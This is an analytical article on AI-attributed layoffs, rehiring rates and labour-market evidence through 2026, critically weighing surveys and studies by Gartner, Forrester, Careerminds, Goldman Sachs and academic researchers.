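*AI-led layoffs* (2026), a survey by the outplacement company Careerminds, found much more rehiring. Careerminds surveyed 600 human resources professionals who had made layoffs in the previous 12 months. About 33% of companies with AI-led layoffs had already refilled between a quarter and half of the jobs, and about 36% had refilled more than half. If every company counts equally, between 26% and 60% of the jobs had been refilled. About 70% of the companies that rehired did so within six months.

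The higher figure is doubtful for two reasons. More than three quarters of the respondents said their organisation had laid people off because of "technological advancements like AI", but employers attributed only about 5% of the job cuts they announced in the United States in 2025 to AI. Either the sample was unusual or the respondents interpreted the question very broadly. Some respondents were also evidently describing layoffs from before the 12-month period in question, since 2% said they had waited over a year to rehire.

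Careerminds also exaggerates the cost. It states in a subheading that 75% of organisations found that AI redundancies "cost more than they saved", but according to the text below, 31% lost money after rehiring, 42% broke even and 27% came out ahead.

Rehiring doesn't always mean the AI failed. In the Canadian survey, 38% of hiring managers said they had reinstated jobs because AI needed more human oversight and quality control than expected, but just as many cited rising demand, according to Canadian HR Reporter. A company whose AI agent works perfectly may still need more support staff if its customer base doubles.

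A company that blamed AI for an ordinary cost cut may hire again when sales recover, whether or not its AI works. This could be common, since 43% of organisations in Orgvue's second survey gave economic conditions as the main reason for redundancies and 31% gave restructuring. Gartner analyst Kathy Ross also said that economic conditions had influenced most recent cuts. Gartner's forecast of rehiring could therefore come true largely because of the business cycle.

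### Do the cuts pay off?

In Gartner's survey of 350 executives, about 80% of companies had cut staff. Those with high returns had done so at nearly the same rate as those with poor returns. Gartner concluded in its headline that AI layoffs "do not deliver returns", and the survey has become the standard evidence for that claim.

Fortune reported that the companies with high returns "were not the same ones" that had made AI-related cuts. That can't be right if companies with high and low returns cut staff at nearly equal rates, because most of those with high returns must then have made cuts too. The survey found no link between cuts and returns, so it doesn't show that cuts are linked to poor returns.

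The survey also can't show that cuts have no effect. Two companies might each lay off 50 support workers. One has a working AI agent, so it saves money and reports a high return. The other has no agent and cuts the jobs because its AI project has lost money. The survey would count both as companies that reduced staff, one with high returns and one with poor returns. In a sample with equal numbers of each, cuts and returns would be unrelated, even though the cuts made the first company more profitable and the second company's losses came before its layoffs.

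The measure also records only whether a company cut staff, so a company that lost ten people out of 50,000 counts the same as one that lost half. Helen Poitevin, who worked on the study, told Fortune that the cuts looked like "a kind of one-time exercise by many in small amounts". Because 80% of the companies had cut staff, only about 70 had not. Even if the sample was evenly split between companies with high and low returns, chance alone could make the two groups' rates of job cuts differ by up to about eight percentage points, so a modest real difference could easily go unnoticed.

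Severance costs money immediately, but some of the companies were still running AI pilots, so they could hardly have reported the eventual return on a system they hadn't finished.

Gartner recommends "people amplification", meaning investment in skills and roles that let staff get more out of AI, because companies that did this had the highest gains. But the gains may have come before the investment, since companies whose AI already works have more money for training and more reason to train people to use it. To find out what layoffs do, researchers would need to spend several years following similar companies with similar AI, some of which cut jobs and some of which didn't.

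The study does undermine the assumption that a smaller payroll proves an AI investment is working.

### The people who stay

If a company cuts a quarter of its support staff before its AI agent works, the remaining staff each have a third more requests to handle. Once the agent works, it may help less than managers expect. Suppose a company that gets 40,000 requests a month cuts its support staff from 200 to 150, and its agent later drafts replies to 10,000 of those requests. If a person has to check every draft, and checking takes half as long as writing a reply, the checking takes as much time as answering 5,000 requests. The staff then have the equivalent of 35,000 requests to handle, or about 233 each, compared with 200 before the layoffs.

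In a Careerminds survey, 55% of respondents said AI had needed more human oversight than they anticipated, but only 12% said the layoffs had caused more problems than they solved. Another 66% said automation had replaced some of the roles but not all, and 21% said it had replaced them fully without operational problems. Many of those who were disappointed by the extra oversight evidently did not consider the layoffs a failure. Careerminds nevertheless interprets the 55% as the share who found the layoffs not worthwhile, and Hoque and colleagues repeat that interpretation.

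A company can also lose knowledge that it never wrote down. A support worker may know that a certain error message usually means an expired card, or which large customer needs a phone call instead of an email. In the Careerminds survey, 33% of respondents said they had lost critical skills and expertise, and 28% said the remaining staff lacked the skills to fill the gap. This is a particular problem for anticipatory layoffs, because experienced workers are also the people best able to test an AI agent's answers. If they have already left, the company has to judge without their help whether the agent is ready.

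Some of the damage appears later. Almost a third of the Careerminds respondents said that entry-level roles were the most affected, and Gartner warns that cuts deplete "talent pipelines". A company that stops training junior staff saves money now but may have too few experienced people several years later. It may not need them if AI can also do senior work by then, so the harm depends on how much AI improves, which nobody can predict with much confidence.

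The remaining staff may also become less willing to work hard or to stay. Hoque and colleagues cite a survey of 5,400 US employees in which 44% of those at organisations that had made layoffs felt engaged at work, compared with 51% overall. The overall figure includes those organisations, so the gap between companies with and without layoffs must be wider than seven points. In the same survey, 58% of employees who had kept their jobs became more likely to look for work elsewhere.

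These figures cover layoffs for any reason, and companies in trouble may have had unhappy staff before they cut anyone, so the figures don't show that blaming AI makes matters worse. Hoque and colleagues argue that it does, because people who fear that AI will replace them avoid experimenting with it. Ma and colleagues provide better evidence for this. They found that employee reviews became more negative about AI after AI layoffs.

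If they are right, cutting jobs early can delay the automation that was supposed to justify the cuts, because an AI agent depends on staff to report its mistakes and explain how they handle difficult cases. AI washing could cause the same distrust at a company that has no plans to automate.

### Was Forrester right about 2026?

Forrester's prediction that employers would reverse half of AI-attributed layoffs can't be scored yet, and perhaps never will be. Forrester did not say which layoffs it meant. HRD's *When AI redundancies backfire* reports that Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 71,825 AI-attributed job cuts in the United States from 2023 to the end of 2025. Reversing half of those would mean refilling about 36,000 jobs. If the forecast also includes the 142,393 cuts announced between January and November 2026, the number rises to about 107,000. Companies have hardly had time to reverse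 the nearly 21,000 cuts they announced in November, and they may not even have made many of them yet.

The known reversals are far smaller. Commonwealth Bank reversed 45 job cuts, and Klarna began its reversal with two freelance agents. These small numbers are weak evidence against Forrester's prediction, because Forrester expected employers to reverse the layoffs quietly. A company has no duty to announce that it has hired a contractor to do work it once said AI would take over.

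The best measured rate of rehiring comes from Visier, which sells software for analysing personnel data. Its *Layoff Boomerangs* draws on records of 2.4 million employees at 142 organisations and finds that about 5.3% of laid-off employees eventually returned to the same employer. Personnel records don't depend on anyone's memory or willingness to admit a mistake. Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) presented the result as a sign that AI might not reduce headcount as much as people expected.

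Visier's data includes layoffs of every kind. According to Briefly's *Here are the workers who are most likely to 'boomerang' back*, it runs from 2018 to 2024, so it ends before nearly all the layoffs Forrester's forecast covers. Briefly also says it counts people who returned within 15 months. That leaves out new employees and contractors who took over the work, though Forrester expected many of the jobs to return that way.

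Visier's rate is more useful as a baseline for Gartner's 2029 forecast. If Gartner means that 30% of laid-off workers will return to their old employers, the rate would have to be nearly six times what Visier measured. Gartner allows more than 15 months, but many of those workers will have found other jobs by then. The forecast is much more plausible if it also counts new people hired to do the old work.

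Employer surveys conflict on whether half of the cut jobs return, as Forrester predicted. In Canada, 34% of companies had reinstated positions, so if all had cut the same number of jobs, at most 34% of those jobs had returned. Counting work sent offshore could raise that share. The Careerminds range of 26% to 60% includes Forrester's figure but is too wide to confirm it. A proper test would start with a list of AI-attributed layoffs and check after a year or two who was doing the work, including contractors abroad.

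Even a reliable rate from these surveys might not apply to the layoffs of 2026. The Orgvue and Careerminds respondents had all answered by February, so they described cuts that companies made with older AI. A company that laid off support staff in the spring of 2026 could use a much better agent by December and may never need to rehire those people.

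## Is AI now replacing workers after all?

AI is probably replacing some workers, but only in a few occupations and mainly because employers are hiring fewer young people there. Broad employment data show no mass replacement up to the autumn of 2026. But Gownder's remark about clients with no AI ready is almost a year old, and AI has improved considerably since then. Layoff counts also don't include slower hiring, so AI could be reducing the number of jobs even if employers still wrongly blame it for many layoffs.

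### What a company can buy in December 2026

AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the length of task AI models can complete with 50% reliability has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that pace held through 2026, the tasks models can complete in December are about 12 times as long as in January, when Gownder wrote.

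A 50% success rate is more useful in some jobs than in others. A programmer can test an agent's code and discard what fails, so the agent still saves work. On a support desk, the failures may reach customers before anyone notices.

Programming is also where AI has taken over the most work. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic has an interest in promoting its product, but it would risk legal trouble by misleading investors in a filing. Its engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it, so Claude has taken over the central task of their job without eliminating the job.

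Companies can also use AI without building anything, by subscribing to a general-purpose model that staff can use the same day. Gownder's estimate of 18 to 24 months is for setting up a system that performs the tasks of a job. Andy Challenger told Human Resources Director that many of the companies he works with approve Microsoft's Copilot for internal use, and that IT staff also rely on Claude and ChatGPT. A Forrester client could therefore have truthfully said that it had no mature, vetted application while hundreds of its employees used AI every day.

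Forrester's test has a weakness because AI can reduce the number of workers a company needs without doing the whole job itself. On the hypothetical support desk, each of the 200 workers closes 200 requests a month. If a chatbot that drafts replies lets each of them close 220, the company could cut 18 jobs because of AI, even though no AI system answers customers on its own.

Jason Furman, who chaired the White House's Council of Economic Advisers from 2013 to 2017, thinks the savings could be much larger in some offices. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), he estimated in November that about ten people with AI could handle much of the analytical work of the council, which had roughly 35 staff in his time. He did not propose cutting staff, and he considers meetings, testimony and persuasion harder to automate. He also built a system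 that produced a 65-page economics paper about six hours after a short prompt, but he judged the paper too weak for a mid-level journal.

Cheaper analysis can also lead people to ask for more of it. Casey Mulligan, another former economist at the council, said AI tools he built in two federal offices helped increase demand for economists.

### How widely companies use it

A quarter of US business establishments use AI, according to Census Bureau figures from a Goldman Sachs analysis (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). In computing and publishing the share is above 60%. The bureau broadened its question in November 2025 to cover AI in "any business function", so older figures aren't comparable.

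Companies are adopting AI faster than they planned, with 25.0% now using it, 2.3 percentage points more than businesses predicted six months earlier. The 28.2% that expect to be using AI within the next six months probably include current users. Lichtenberg writes that they are "another" 28.2%, which would bring the total to 53%, but the previous forecast was only about 22.7%.

The share of workers whose employer uses AI is probably higher than a quarter, because large workplaces adopt it more often. But the Census figure can't show how much work AI has taken over, because it counts a shop whose owner writes adverts with a chatbot the same as a company whose AI agent handles thousands of customer requests.

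Evidence of financial results is weaker than evidence of use. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, published in August, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. The effect could have grown within that 37%, but it had not spread to many more companies. Tom's Hardware cites a 2026 survey of chief executives by the consulting firm Oliver Wyman in which 67% of companies were still mainly planning or piloting AI. On that evidence, many employers still lacked a finished system well into 2026, as Forrester had described.

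### More code, but not as much more software

Two 2026 studies of programmers help explain why AI can do so much of the work and still replace relatively few people. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double. The company did not later reverse a larger share of them, so the extra code doesn't seem to have been noticeably worse. But developers can also raise the number of pull requests by splitting their work into smaller pieces, which the count would not reveal.

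According to a September 2026 article by MIT Sloan, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

The difference matters to a manager planning layoffs. If 100 programmers produce 180% more code, 36 could write as much as all of them did before, so a manager who counts code would think 64 jobs unnecessary. If they produce 30% more releases, the company needs 77 of them to keep releasing software at the old rate, so a manager who counts releases would think 23 jobs unnecessary. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and make sure it works with everything else. Block, too, pointed to code per engineer, the measure most likely to exaggerate what AI can replace.

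Even so, 23 jobs in 100 would be a large loss. If customers don't want more software, employers have little reason to pay for the extra releases. The study is evidence that AI can make some programmers redundant, but far fewer than the volume of code suggests.

### Why slower hiring escapes the layoff counts

Suppose five of a company's 200 support workers quit each month, and the company doesn't replace them because an AI agent now handles their share of the requests. After ten months, 150 are left. AI has eliminated 50 jobs that other people could have applied for. But the company hasn't laid anyone off, so the lost jobs don't appear in WARN notices or in Challenger, Gray & Christmas's count of job cuts.

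Small changes in hiring matter more than most layoffs because so many people change jobs. US employers hired 5.4 million people in September 2026 and laid off 1.6 million, according to official figures in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If hiring fell by 1% and nothing else changed, there would be 54,000 fewer jobs each month. Job cuts that employers attributed to AI averaged about 13,000 a month between January and November. A fall in hiring too small for most people to notice could therefore eliminate four times as many jobs as all the announced AI layoffs.

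Forrester could therefore be right about layoffs even if AI is reducing employment. A company that lost customers might blame AI for cutting 50 jobs, while another quietly leaves 50 jobs unfilled because its AI works.

The US labour market in 2026 fits this possibility, because hiring was slow and layoffs were rare. In early November, the four-week average of new unemployment claims was 195,000 a week, which Goldman called the lowest in the series' history. Unemployment fell to 4.0% that month, according to Gould's *A weakening labor market*. Goldman's economists expect these conditions to last about another year before AI displaces more people.

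Slow hiring may have other causes, however. An employer that lays off few people and loses few to other companies has few vacancies to fill. Fortune (2026) reports that Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo offers a similar explanation for young people's trouble finding work.

The largest estimate of missing jobs comes from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US. They found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

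Not all of that shortfall is due to AI. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom, and a trend line from before 2020 can't show what employment would have been without AI. Hoque and colleagues quote an earlier Goldman estimate that AI had meant about 16,000 fewer jobs a month over the previous year, counting slower hiring. Even if AI had reduced employment by that much every month since April 2023, the total would be around 690,000 jobs, less than half of the shortfall.

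### What Goldman, Yale and Lightcast see

Goldman's more recent estimate, from June 2026, is a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in industries affected by AI. That is 132,000 a year, or roughly 0.08% of all US jobs. In the first half of 2026, employers attributed about 17,000 announced job cuts a month to AI. That is more than Goldman's estimate, even though a net figure should also reflect jobs left unfilled. Either AI created enough jobs in those industries to make up the difference, or many of the announced cuts had not happened yet or had other causes.

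AI is also creating jobs in construction. Goldman estimates that construction work linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than the industry's usual trend implies. That would offset 29 months of job losses at 11,000 a month. But these jobs end when the buildings are finished, and they do little to help a customer service worker in another state.

Goldman does see damage in particular industries. In August, the bank described the effects as clearly visible but "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). By late October, they had spread from technology to finance, telecommunications and administrative services, according to a Goldman memo. In the bank's December analysis, sectors that used more AI tended to have higher unemployment and, outside manufacturing, slower employment growth,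 a statistically significant relationship.

EconoTimes reports that a 14 October update from the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment. Changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival either. An effect in a few industries could easily disappear in data on the whole workforce, so Yale's result is better evidence against mass replacement than against the narrower losses Goldman describes.

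Elena Magrini, the economist at Lightcast, also rejected the idea of mass replacement in October. "Simply put, we are not seeing that in the labor data," she told Human Resources Director. In Europe, the European Central Bank found no significant overall difference in job creation or destruction between companies that use AI and those that don't, according to Tom's Hardware.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

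*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI is reducing hiring. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other employers. The main sample follows the same companies from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month.

The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could affect, whether or not anyone uses one. They compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in those two groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three. Older workers had no comparable gap.

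The losses came from reduced hiring. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and this decline was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure. So even if AI caused the whole 19% gap, the study would not support employers that blame AI for layoffs.

The gap was already 15% in July 2025, half a year before Gownder's remark. Few companies had systems that could take over a job then, so if AI caused the gap, they must have been hiring fewer people because of general-purpose tools or expectations about AI. The gap has also not widened faster as AI improved. It grew by almost half a percentage point a month up to July 2025 and by slightly over a third of a point a month over the next 11 months. But the data end in June 2026, before the newest models came out.

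The total effect on employment is small because the study found the gap only among young workers. The decline in the two most exposed groups removed about 6% of the jobs held by 22- to 25-year-olds, or less than 0.6% of all jobs in the sample. Growth in other occupations offset most of this loss, leaving employment in this age group about 2% lower.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' best evidence that AI is responsible is that youth employment fell most in occupations where people mainly had Claude do tasks for them. It did not fall in the same way where people mainly had Claude help them, a distinction the researchers drew from Anthropic's data. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern.

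The size of the gap is less certain. In a version of the sample that goes back to 2018, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves this to 9 points. Education may be part of how AI affects jobs, because language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. Or employment in graduate jobs may be weak for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. The study's results are consistent with both explanations.

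The decline may also be smaller nationwide. Between 2022 and 2024, the corresponding gap was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the margin of error for the survey's figure included zero. ADP's sample overrepresents large companies and exposed occupations.

### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

Frank and colleagues argue that generative AI may not be the root cause. They used monthly unemployment benefit records from 2015 to October 2025 to estimate how likely people in each major occupational group were to be claiming benefits. In occupations exposed to AI, this risk began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, and then levelled off when AI would have been expected to increase it.

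The change closely followed interest rates, which the US Federal Reserve began raising in March 2022. Once Frank and colleagues accounted for the possibility that higher rates could affect exposed occupations differently, they found no significant additional effect in the period after ChatGPT's release. They also examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates from 2021 onward were entering exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, a decline that also began before ChatGPT.

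This makes November 2022 a poor starting date for measuring AI's effect, but it does not rule out a later effect. The benefit records miss many of the people most likely to be harmed, such as graduates who have never had a job and often can't claim unemployment benefits. The records also end before employers began blaming AI for job cuts in large numbers.

Interest rates also explain the later figures less well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap for young workers kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall. Employment in AI-exposed occupations had grown faster than in others during the pandemic, so some decline was to be expected. But by late 2022 these occupations had roughly returned to their 2018–19 position relative to others, and young workers' employment in them then fell well below that level.

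A newer study, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), uses the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed did not change the result.

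Graduates can miss out on jobs because of AI without becoming unemployed. Someone who would have become a programmer in 2021 might now work in a shop, which would lower employment in exposed occupations but leave the unemployment rate unchanged. Fairlie and Wu's findings are therefore compatible with those of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who also found that jobs in less exposed occupations offset most of the loss.

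Unemployment benefit claims in California offer some evidence of actual layoffs. In *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) found no statewide surge in claims from occupations exposed to AI up to May 2026. But after ChatGPT's release, claims rose among college-educated workers in those occupations, and rose sharply among exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area. Claims were also high in the technology sector, which had hired heavily during the pandemic, so overhiring could explain part of the increase. In the September update, the three-month average of claims from highly exposed occupations was falling.

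| Research | Newest data | Main result | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Payroll records to June 2026 | Young workers' employment in exposed jobs is 19% below that of their less exposed peers | Many small companies; whether AI is the cause |
| Frank and colleagues | Benefit records to October 2025 | Unemployment risk rose before ChatGPT, then levelled off | People who were never hired; all of 2026 |
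| Fairlie and Wu | Household survey to August 2026 | No jump in graduate unemployment | Graduates who took other kinds of work |
| Hyman and colleagues | California benefit claims to September 2026 | No statewide surge, but more claims in some groups | People who were never hired |
| Yale Budget Lab | Update of October 2026 | No link between AI use and employment | Effects in small groups |
| Goldman Sachs | Estimate of June 2026 | About 11,000 fewer jobs a month in affected industries | Jobs AI creates elsewhere, such as in construction |

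### The occupations closest to replacement

Customer service comes closest to real replacement among ordinary salaried jobs. Klarna and Salesforce have deployed systems that handle a large share of their customers' questions, and Goldman lists customer service among the occupations where AI is holding back employment. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, also singles it out when describing the fall in employment among young workers. Employment of older customer service workers stayed fairly stable or grew. Perhaps they handle more of the difficult cases, or employers may be reluctant to dismiss experienced staff.

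Software development has a similar divide between younger and older workers. Lichtenberg reports that unemployment is now higher among young technology workers than among technology workers overall. AI can write most of a company's code, but the gap between the code written and the software released suggests that companies still need people for much of the remaining work. Employers may be spending less on beginners because experienced programmers have less simple work to give them.

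In the Oliver Wyman survey, the share of companies planning to reduce junior roles rose from 17% to 43% in a year. But companies with better returns from AI were somewhat more likely than others to shift towards junior staff. Some evidently want young people who already know how to use the tools.

Goldman also sees losses in marketing and graphic design. Freelance writers and translators may be even easier to replace, because clients buy single texts from them instead of employing them to do many different tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which writing jobs on one online platform fell by 2% within four months of ChatGPT's release, and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2%. It also cites research which found that demand fell sharply for freelance writing and translation but rose by 24% for machine learning programming. When a client uses a chatbot instead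 of a freelance translator, there is no layoff announcement, and the lost work doesn't appear in payroll records like ADP's.
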